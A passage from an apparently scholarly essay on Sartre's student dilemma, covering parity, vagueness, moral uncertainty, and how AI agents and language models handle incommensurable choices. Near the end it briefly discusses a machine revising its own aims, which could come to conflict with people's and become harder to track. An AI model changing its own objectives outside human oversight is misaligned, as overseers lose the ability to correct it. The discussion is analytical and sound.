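Raz concluded that incommensurable options cannot be compared at all. The philosopher Ruth Chang disagrees, partly because of what Andersson and Herlitz call the chaining argument. Their example compares a novelist with a poet, but the argument also applies to the student. A version of leaving that is almost bound to fail is clearly worse than staying, so those two options can be compared. Suppose the student's chances then improve a little at a time until they match his actual chances. It would be odd if one small improvement made comparison impossible, so staying and leaving with his actual chances must be comparable too. Critics have questioned the argument, which resembles the reasoning that removing one grain never stops a heap from being a heap.

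If the options are comparable, but neither is better and they are not equal, they must stand in a fourth relation, which Chang calls parity. In *Hard Choices* (2017), Chang illustrates it with lemon sorbet and apple pie. They differ in how good they taste, since one is tart and refreshing and the other sweet and comforting, but the difference does not favour either. Options are on a par when they are valuable in very different ways but are still in the same neighbourhood of value overall. Staying and leaving fit this description fairly well.

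Chang describes most reasons as "given", meaning that they come from facts outside a person's will, such as the mother's need. But when the given reasons are on a par, Chang thinks a person can create a new one by committing himself to an option, as people do to a spouse or a cause. Broome applies this to the student. If he commits himself to his mother, he gains a new reason to stay, which may make staying the better choice for him. Chang says he can also "drift", which means choosing an option on the reasons he already has without committing himself to it, as some people do when they go to law school to please their parents.

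This sounds like Sartre, and Chang agrees with him that people make themselves who they are through such choices. But her commitments only add to reasons that already exist. The student could not give himself sufficient reason to denounce his neighbours by committing to it, because the given reasons against it are too strong. And if he commits himself to fighting, his mother's need is still a reason, which is why he should write to her. Sartre would also have judged the drifter more harshly. Chang concludes that if, as Sartre says, no reasons or values precede the young man's choice, he would not be choosing as a rational agent. He can therefore face a hard choice in her sense only if Sartre is wrong about that.

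Chang's proposal has a weakness similar to Sartre's trouble with projects. She says that a person can undo a commitment in the next moment if he can no longer put himself behind it, so a student who wavered all night could gain and lose a decisive reason several times. This is less damaging for Chang than for Sartre, because a student who loses his commitment still has the reasons he started with. But a reason may not justify much if he can cancel it whenever it becomes inconvenient.

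### Vagueness

Broome thinks no fourth relation is needed, because "better" is vague. Staying may be neither clearly better than leaving nor clearly not better, just as some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald. The usual way to model this is to treat a vague word as a set of precise meanings and to call a statement definitely true if it is true on all of them. The table above also fits this view if each weight stands for one precise meaning of "better" instead of one permissible preference. The arithmetic is the same, but on Broome's view the student's choice to stay may be only borderline permissible, whereas for Hájek and Rabinowicz he is fully entitled to his preference.

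Broome argues for vagueness with a story about the student. One day he can stay with his mother or take a fairly safe route to Britain, and he stays. The next day the safe route has closed, he is offered a more dangerous one, and he goes. Something has gone wrong, because he has ended up with the dangerous journey when he could have had the safer one. Yet if both routes are incommensurable with staying, neither choice seems wrong.

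Vagueness can explain this. Suppose the safe route scores (3, 7.5) and the dangerous one (3, 7). If the weight on devotion is below about 0.52, he should have taken the safe route, and if it is above 0.5, he should have refused the dangerous one. Every weight meets at least one of these conditions, so he definitely made a wrong choice, although it may be indeterminate which.

In her chapter of *Value Incommensurability*, Chang takes the opposite view of such sequences. Her example is someone who gives up a banking career for interior design and then goes back to banking without the year-end bonus. She thinks this person may have done nothing irrational, because hard choices are points at which people can change direction, even if they lose something by it. Her verdict is more natural if the student left on the second day because he had lain awake and come to see the war differently. If only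 the route changed, he has made his journey more dangerous for no reason. Broome's view is less strict than one might expect, since he denies that having stayed on the first day obliges the student to stay on the second.

Chang's better objection is that stipulation can settle a vague question but not the student's. If it is unclear whether a man is bald, people can decide to count him as bald, and nothing remains to be discovered. But if the student decided to count staying as "better", he would still not know what to do. Some philosophers reply that his remaining doubt is only anxiety about the high stakes. Chang answers with the example of a teacher who has to say which of two very different finger paintings is more beautiful. The stakes are low, but an arbitrary ruling still leaves the question open.

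Broome also argues that vagueness explains why leaving gets gradually closer to being better as the journey gets safer, whereas simply calling the options "incommensurable" treats all the middle cases alike. This was an advantage over older accounts, but Hájek and Rabinowicz's degrees of commensurability now provide the same gradation without vagueness.

### Hidden answers

Perhaps one option is better and the student cannot tell which. Wang describes epistemicism, the theory that such choices are hard only because of ignorance, as a minority position, but it is difficult to refute. Suppose the correct weight on devotion is exactly 0.55. Staying then scores 5.3 and leaving scores 4.8, or 5.025 with the improvement, so staying is better in both cases. A student who knew only that the weight was between 0.4 and 0.6 could not say which option was better, with or without the improvement. He would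 respond to the small-improvement test exactly as if the options were incommensurable. The test assumes that neither option is better, and his failure to see which is better does not establish that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about moral dilemmas: not knowing which of two duties prevails does not show that neither does.

Chang replies that we have authority over some comparisons. If I taste the sorbet and the pie and find neither tastier, there is no hidden fact about which tastes better to me. The same goes for whether a week of severe pain is worse than a year of moderate headaches. If these choices can be hard without ignorance, others may be too. This is persuasive about desserts, but the student has no such authority over whether his mother's claim outweighs his country's. Chang adds that a person can be certain enough for practical purposes that neither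 option is better, as he can be certain enough that he turned off the kitchen lights. But the student seems not to know whether either option is better. Epistemicists, however, have to believe in an exact weight that he might never discover no matter how carefully he reflected, and many philosophers find that hard to accept.

### Acting on doubts about morality

If there is a right answer that the student doesn't yet know, he still has to act before he finds it. Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about which moral view is correct, rather than about the facts or the consequences. In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), the philosophers William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord argue that people should treat it much as they treat uncertainty about facts. On their account, when the values that different moral views assign can be compared, the student should choose the option with the highest expected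 choiceworthiness. To calculate this, he multiplies the option's value under each view by his confidence in that view and adds up the results.

The following application to the student is again invented. He has 0.6 confidence in the morality of devotion, under which staying scores 10 and leaving scores 0, and 0.4 confidence in the wider morality, under which staying scores 0 and leaving scores 12.

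- Staying: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6
- Leaving: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 12 = 4.8

On these scores, he should stay. But it is not obvious why leaving should score 12 rather than 24. If he doubles every score on the wider morality's scale, their order and proportions stay the same, but leaving comes to 9.6, more than the 6 for staying. Leaving comes out ahead whenever it scores more than 15 on that scale.

Neither morality includes a way to convert its units into the other's. We can judge that the student would wrong his mother more by leaving for good than by leaving for a month, because both judgements belong to the same morality. It is much less clear how to compare the wrong of leaving, according to one view, with the wrong of staying, according to a view that rejects the first. Bykvist's chapter in *Value Incommensurability* is about comparisons across categories, such as whether something is better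 as a table than someone is as a president, and the editors suggest that an account of these might help with comparing theories. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord also propose rescaling theories whose scales cannot be compared directly, so that their scores have the same spread. If the student does this for his two options alone, the weight of each morality depends only on his confidence in it, so he stays.

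A simpler rule is to follow the theory he finds most credible. Under this rule he should also stay, and he does not need to compare the theories' scales. But the result does not depend on how much is at stake. He would still have to stay even if leaving were a minor fault under the morality of devotion and staying were a terrible one under the wider morality. The result does depend on how he counts theories. Suppose he notices two versions of the morality of devotion, one about parents and one about anyone who depends on him, and divides his confidence equally between them. Each now has 0.3 and the wider morality has 0.4, so under the rule he should leave, although he is no more sympathetic to fighting than before.

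In the earlier example, a weight of 0.6 on devotion meant that the student's mother and the national cause both mattered, in certain proportions. Here, a confidence of 0.6 means that he thinks one view is probably right, and each view gives the other's concern no value. The moral remainder is easier to understand if both claims were real, although Sartre's description of the student as hesitating between two kinds of morality sounds like moral uncertainty. If he were only uncertain, and he left and the wider morality were correct, he would have no reason to think he had failed his mother, only a lingering suspicion that he might have.

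### Whether this answers Sartre

Sartre would have said that the student has nothing to be uncertain about, because no moral fact exists before he chooses. If the student were completely sure of this, the method could not help him, because it requires some confidence in a morality that ranks his options.

Most people who read Sartre are less sure. Suppose that the student is half convinced that nothing has value, and divides the other half in the same ratio as before, with 0.3 for the morality of devotion and 0.2 for the wider one. On the original scales, staying comes to 3 and leaving to 2.4, so he should still stay. The possibility that nothing matters gives him no reason to do one thing rather than the other, so it drops out. Sartre's lecture would then make no difference to a student who found it merely plausible. (Some philosophers doubt that one can simply enter "nothing matters" as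 a zero, because a view that denies all value does not say that the options are equally good.)

Sartre's own view is that an option gets its value from being chosen. This is harder to include in the calculation, because the student would have to know what he was going to choose before he could work out what he ought to choose.

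## What the case shows about machines that choose between values

Philosophers have asked whether a machine that has to balance several values could face a choice like the student's. *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, a 2026 conference paper by Wang, uses the student as the classic example of a hard choice, a choice between incommensurable options. People can notice that such a choice is hard and can often settle it by deliberating, but Wang argues that current AI agents can do neither.

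### Weighted sums and Pareto fronts

An agent with several objectives usually combines them into one number by giving each a weight, a method called scalarisation. In one of Wang's examples, a self-driving car's planning software scores the possible paths at every time step for safety, comfort, progress, lane position and energy use, then takes the path with the best weighted total. Engineers set the weights by trying them out in test scenarios. The weights determine how risk is shared out on the road, though nobody claims that they express a defensible moral view of how to share it.

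A machine that chooses by giving each option a single score can only rank two options or tie them, because two scores are either equal or one is larger. It cannot represent the options as incommensurable. In the small-improvement test, even the smallest improvement to one of two tied options makes the machine prefer it, whereas the student might still prefer neither.

The alternative is to keep the objectives separate and list the Pareto-optimal options. An option is Pareto-optimal if no other option does better on one objective without doing worse on another. Wang's example is the allocation of livers from dead donors. If hospitals share livers over longer distances, the sickest patients get a fairer chance wherever they live, but the organs spend longer in transit and may be damaged. Dimitris Bertsimas and colleagues used American transplant records to simulate hundreds of rules. One rule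 ranks patients by medical urgency minus a fixed penalty for their distance from the donor's hospital. The researchers compared the rules on total deaths, regional differences in access, transport distance and how sick the recipients were. They showed which rules were Pareto-optimal and left policymakers to choose among those.

Wang doesn't object to this division of labour, but points out that you can tell little from the list about how the options on it compare. Preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake can both be Pareto-optimal, since each offers something the other lacks, yet nobody finds that choice hard. Two baskets of fruit can also both be on the list if a shopper thinks they're exactly equal. Staying and leaving would both be on the student's list, even if his only way of leaving led to an office job filling in forms, as long as that job did slightly more for France than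 staying.

Wang also argues that a choice isn't necessarily hard just because a model spreads its probabilities evenly over the options. A 50/50 split could mean that the options are incommensurable, but it could also mean that they are equally good or that the model lacks information.

### Three consequences for alignment

Wang draws three consequences for alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave in line with human intentions and values.

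The "blockage problem" is that most moral outlooks do not give exact relative weights to values such as fairness and efficiency. If no exact weights are correct, engineers who have to enter exact weights cannot align a machine with such an outlook. This would be true even if all ethicists agreed and had no doubts, because the machine would still rank the options when every ethicist was certain that the choice was hard.

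The "untrustworthiness problem" is that we may distrust a machine that never finds anything hard, just as Wang thinks we would suspect something was wrong with the student if he had formed a preference easily. This is the weakest of the three problems. Wang concedes that people have long let ordinary software make choices for them without requiring it to hesitate, and a machine could also win trust by displaying hesitation that had no effect on what it did.

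The "unreliability problem" concerns the records of people's choices on which developers often train models. If someone picks Lisbon over Barcelona for a holiday, the record is the same whether he preferred Lisbon, picked it arbitrarily, or found the choice hard and then deliberated his way to a preference. The small-improvement test could show that he does not think the cities equal, but he might respond the same way if he were merely unsure which he would enjoy more, so Wang is right that people's choices alone don't show how they compare the options.

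### Several sets of weights

Wang's proposed remedy borrows from Hájek and Rabinowicz, who compare the permissible ways of ranking options to the members of a jury. The agent would contain several reward models, which score options, and each would weight the objectives slightly differently. If every model ranks the same option highest, the agent prefers it. If every model scores the options equally, the agent is indifferent. If the models' rankings differ, the choice is hard. If the weights on devotion ran from 0.4 to 0.6, as in the earlier invented example, the agent would mark the student's choice as hard, and would still do so if leaving became slightly better.

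Wang has not tested this proposal, which would probably be slower and more expensive than a single reward model. Designers would also have to decide which weights to include. If they allowed only weights from 0.55 to 0.6, every reward model would favour staying and the agent would treat the choice as easy. This brings back part of the blockage problem, although a mistake in setting the limits would matter only for choices near them.

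An epistemicist could use the same reward models and interpret their disagreement as ignorance of the one correct weight. Wang insists that incommensurability is different from uncertainty, but here the machine would compute the same thing either way, and only the designers' beliefs about the weights would differ.

### Picking and resolving

A machine that recognised a hard choice could easily pick an option, for example at random, but Wang thinks it still could not resolve the choice. To resolve it, an agent has to come to prefer one option by deliberating, without learning new facts. People do this by reconsidering what they want and what matters most to them. If the student had joined the Free French after deliberating, he would have remade himself in a way he would not have by tossing a coin.

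According to Wang, no known technology lets a machine change its objectives like this. Some systems adjust their own reward functions, but they do so through procedures that people designed for their own purposes. Wang assumes this and does not try to prove it. People differ from machines here partly in degree, since the student did not design the upbringing that taught him to care about his mother and his country. But nobody made him for a purpose, whereas the machine was made for one, like Sartre's paper-knife.

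Wang wants the new preference to come from deliberation. Resolving a choice in this sense therefore differs from making a radical choice, which, like a random pick, rests on no prior reason. It is closer to what Taylor thought the student was doing than to what Sartre told him to do.

### Deferring, randomising or revising

A machine that has identified a hard choice can defer to a human, pick at random, or revise its own aims. In *Human in the Loop!* (2024), Chang supports deferring. She thinks it is too late to confine machines to giving advice, because banks already let algorithms decide who qualifies for a mortgage. She therefore wants machines to learn to recognise options on a par. Wang quotes her as saying that a machine facing such options "should halt its processing and await human input". She allows a coin toss when the chooser is uncertain or the options cannot be compared, but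 thinks that nothing about options on a par could ever justify one. A person can instead commit to an option, and the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* reports her as saying that machines can never do this. Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model* describes her publicly funded project to redesign how AI systems handle such choices.

Wang objects that deferring often defeats the purpose of the machine. A car that handed every hard choice to its driver would be useless and dangerous. In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), Ben Byford similarly doubts that people in a self-driving car will stay alert enough to take over. But people can make the hard choice beforehand. Policymakers choose a rule for allocating donated livers once, not each time a donor dies, and a regulator could openly choose the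 weights that engineers now set for cars by trial and error. This would not cover situations that nobody foresaw.

Picking at random is fast, takes little computation, and may be fair. Wang thinks it suits a choice between Lisbon and Barcelona but not the student's choice. But the outcome of a random pick doesn't depend on anything in the agent, so the agent is less accountable for it. Most philosophers doubt that a machine can be accountable anyway, and the people who installed the randomiser would still be accountable for the outcome.

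A machine that revised its own aims might end up with aims that conflict with ours. Wang notes that it would need to revise them only within limits, but suspects those limits would be hard to set. Its objectives would also become harder for people to track, and people may want to keep some decisions about values for themselves even if a machine could make them. Wang does not say which of the three responses is best. For choices as serious as the student's, deferring seems best when there is time, because its main drawback is delay.

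Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, goes further than Chang and argues that AI can never resolve hard choices, because machine learning needs an objective function. This reduces everything good and bad about a result to one number, and no such number can represent options that are on a par. Goodman adds that a machine could not learn all of a person's values by observation, since people create some of their reasons only when they commit themselves. Goodman's example is a hiring algorithm that has to be fair to men and women. Fairness could mean that both are equally likely to be recommended, or that good candidates of either sex are. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues showed that three conditions underlying many such definitions are in general incompatible. Goodman concludes that the definitions are on a par, that only people can commit to one, and that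 leaving this choice to AI would be "unconscionable".

The conflict between the definitions does not show that they are on a par, because one of them might still be better for hiring. The argument from objective functions is also incomplete, because a function that scores a machine's replies can give its highest score to the reply that neither option is better. Wang accepts that a model could in theory learn to label hard choices this way, but doubts that developers could collect enough reliable labels. Wang also would not count labelling as deliberating.

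Susan Leigh Anderson and Michael Anderson built some of the first programs for ethical decisions. In their contribution to Poulsen and colleagues, they recommend keeping humans in the loop where people disagree about the ethics. They add that their machines are not full ethical agents and that designers and builders should take the blame for what the machines do. Nallur (2020) explains in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* that their early medical program only gave advice. If a patient refused an antibiotic that could save his life, the program advised the nurse to try again to change his mind, but the nurse could ignore the advice.

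Consensus is easier to check than incommensurability, but sorting choices by consensus gives different results. Ethicists might all agree that the student's options are incommensurable, and their consensus wouldn't tell him which to choose. They might also disagree about a choice in which one option really is better.

### Dilemmas as tests

Researchers have also used dilemmas to test whether a machine behaves ethically. The best-known source is the Moral Machine, an online game that asked people whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash and collected nearly 40 million data points. Some of its creators then proposed automating such decisions by aggregating people's answers. LaCroix (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, calls it a category mistake to use dilemmas as benchmarks, because philosophers designed them without right answers, to find out which features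 of a case change our intuitions. A machine that scores well has matched what people said on average, which is a fact about their opinions and doesn't establish what is morally right. Nallur expects engineers to keep using dilemmas anyway, because they need some objective test and nobody has proposed a better one.

LaCroix is right about the student, since a test that marked "stay" as the correct answer would be absurd. But a response can still be wrong when a case has no correct verdict. A tester could check whether a machine's response ruled out informing on the neighbours, included the claims of both the mother and the Free French, and stated that the student would still owe his mother something if he left.

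Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues argue for roughly this kind of testing in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Nature, 2026). They distinguish moral performance, which is producing appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is producing them because of the morally relevant considerations. Their paper sets out a research programme and reports no experiment. In *Discerning What Matters* (2025), Kilov, Hendy and colleagues similarly criticise existing tests for using ready-made dilemmas and for judging models by whether they predict people's verdicts.

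### Language models

Goodman wrote before ChatGPT. Chatbots now readily say that the student's choice is hard and explain why, but Wang does not count this as finding the choice hard. In Wang's view, a language model plays the role of a decision-maker by predicting the next piece of text, even when developers have given it the means to act. It may recommend Lisbon without wanting the wine or the good weather. Wang therefore treats language models as advisers and bases the main argument on examples involving cars and livers.

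That is hard to maintain for language models used as autonomous agents that make ethical decisions, a growing use that Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar describe in *Beyond Verdicts*. A human travel agent who books Lisbon for a client doesn't want the wine either, but still chooses for the client. Wang counts a car's planning software as a decision-maker, even though it doesn't want to arrive. A better reason to separate language models from the planner is that engineers can read the planner's weights, whereas it is hard to find anything in a language model that clearly amounts to weighing objectives. But then the argument about single numbers doesn't carry over to language models, as Wang partly concedes, and experiments have to show what the models can recognise.

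Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, gave language models 14 choices between two patients who needed the same kidney, and repeated the set 60 times for each model. The patients differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependants. People who had faced the same choices picked the less popular patient 17.31 per cent of the time, while the models did so between 0.24 and 6.19 per cent of the time. Claude 3.5 Haiku, unlike most people, preferred patients with fewer dependants. The models also rarely expressed indecision when they were offered the option of a coin flip. Training on a small number of human decisions made the models more indecisive, but did not fully reproduce the human pattern.

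These figures are weaker evidence of overconfidence than they look. The human answers came from many people, whereas each model answered the same questions 60 times, and one person asked 60 times might be just as consistent. If Chang is right, refusing to toss a coin is also the proper response to options on a par. Newer models have replaced the ones in the study, which ranged from GPT-4o to Gemini 2.5 Pro.

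*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf et al., 2025) examines two datasets used to train models, in which human annotators had marked the better reply in each pair. GPT-4o judged which reply, if either, each of 21 principles favoured. The principles conflicted in 15 to 20 per cent of pairs. When the principles that favoured a reply all favoured the same one, annotators still chose the other 28.9 per cent of the time in one dataset and 14.4 per cent in the second. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so 9.3 and 6.9 per cent of the time. GPT-4o did so less than 1 per cent of the time, partly because it had also judged which replies the principles favoured.

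The annotators' choices illustrate the unreliability problem, because the data record which reply someone marked but not why. Principles can also conflict without making a choice hard. Buyl and colleagues count a pair of replies as a conflict even if twenty principles favour one reply and a single principle favours the other, and Wang points out that this is essentially Pareto optimality again. According to Wang, no study has shown that a language model can identify options as incommensurable. Researchers could start by giving a model the small-improvement test with the student's case, although the test would not show whether the model was merely unsure.
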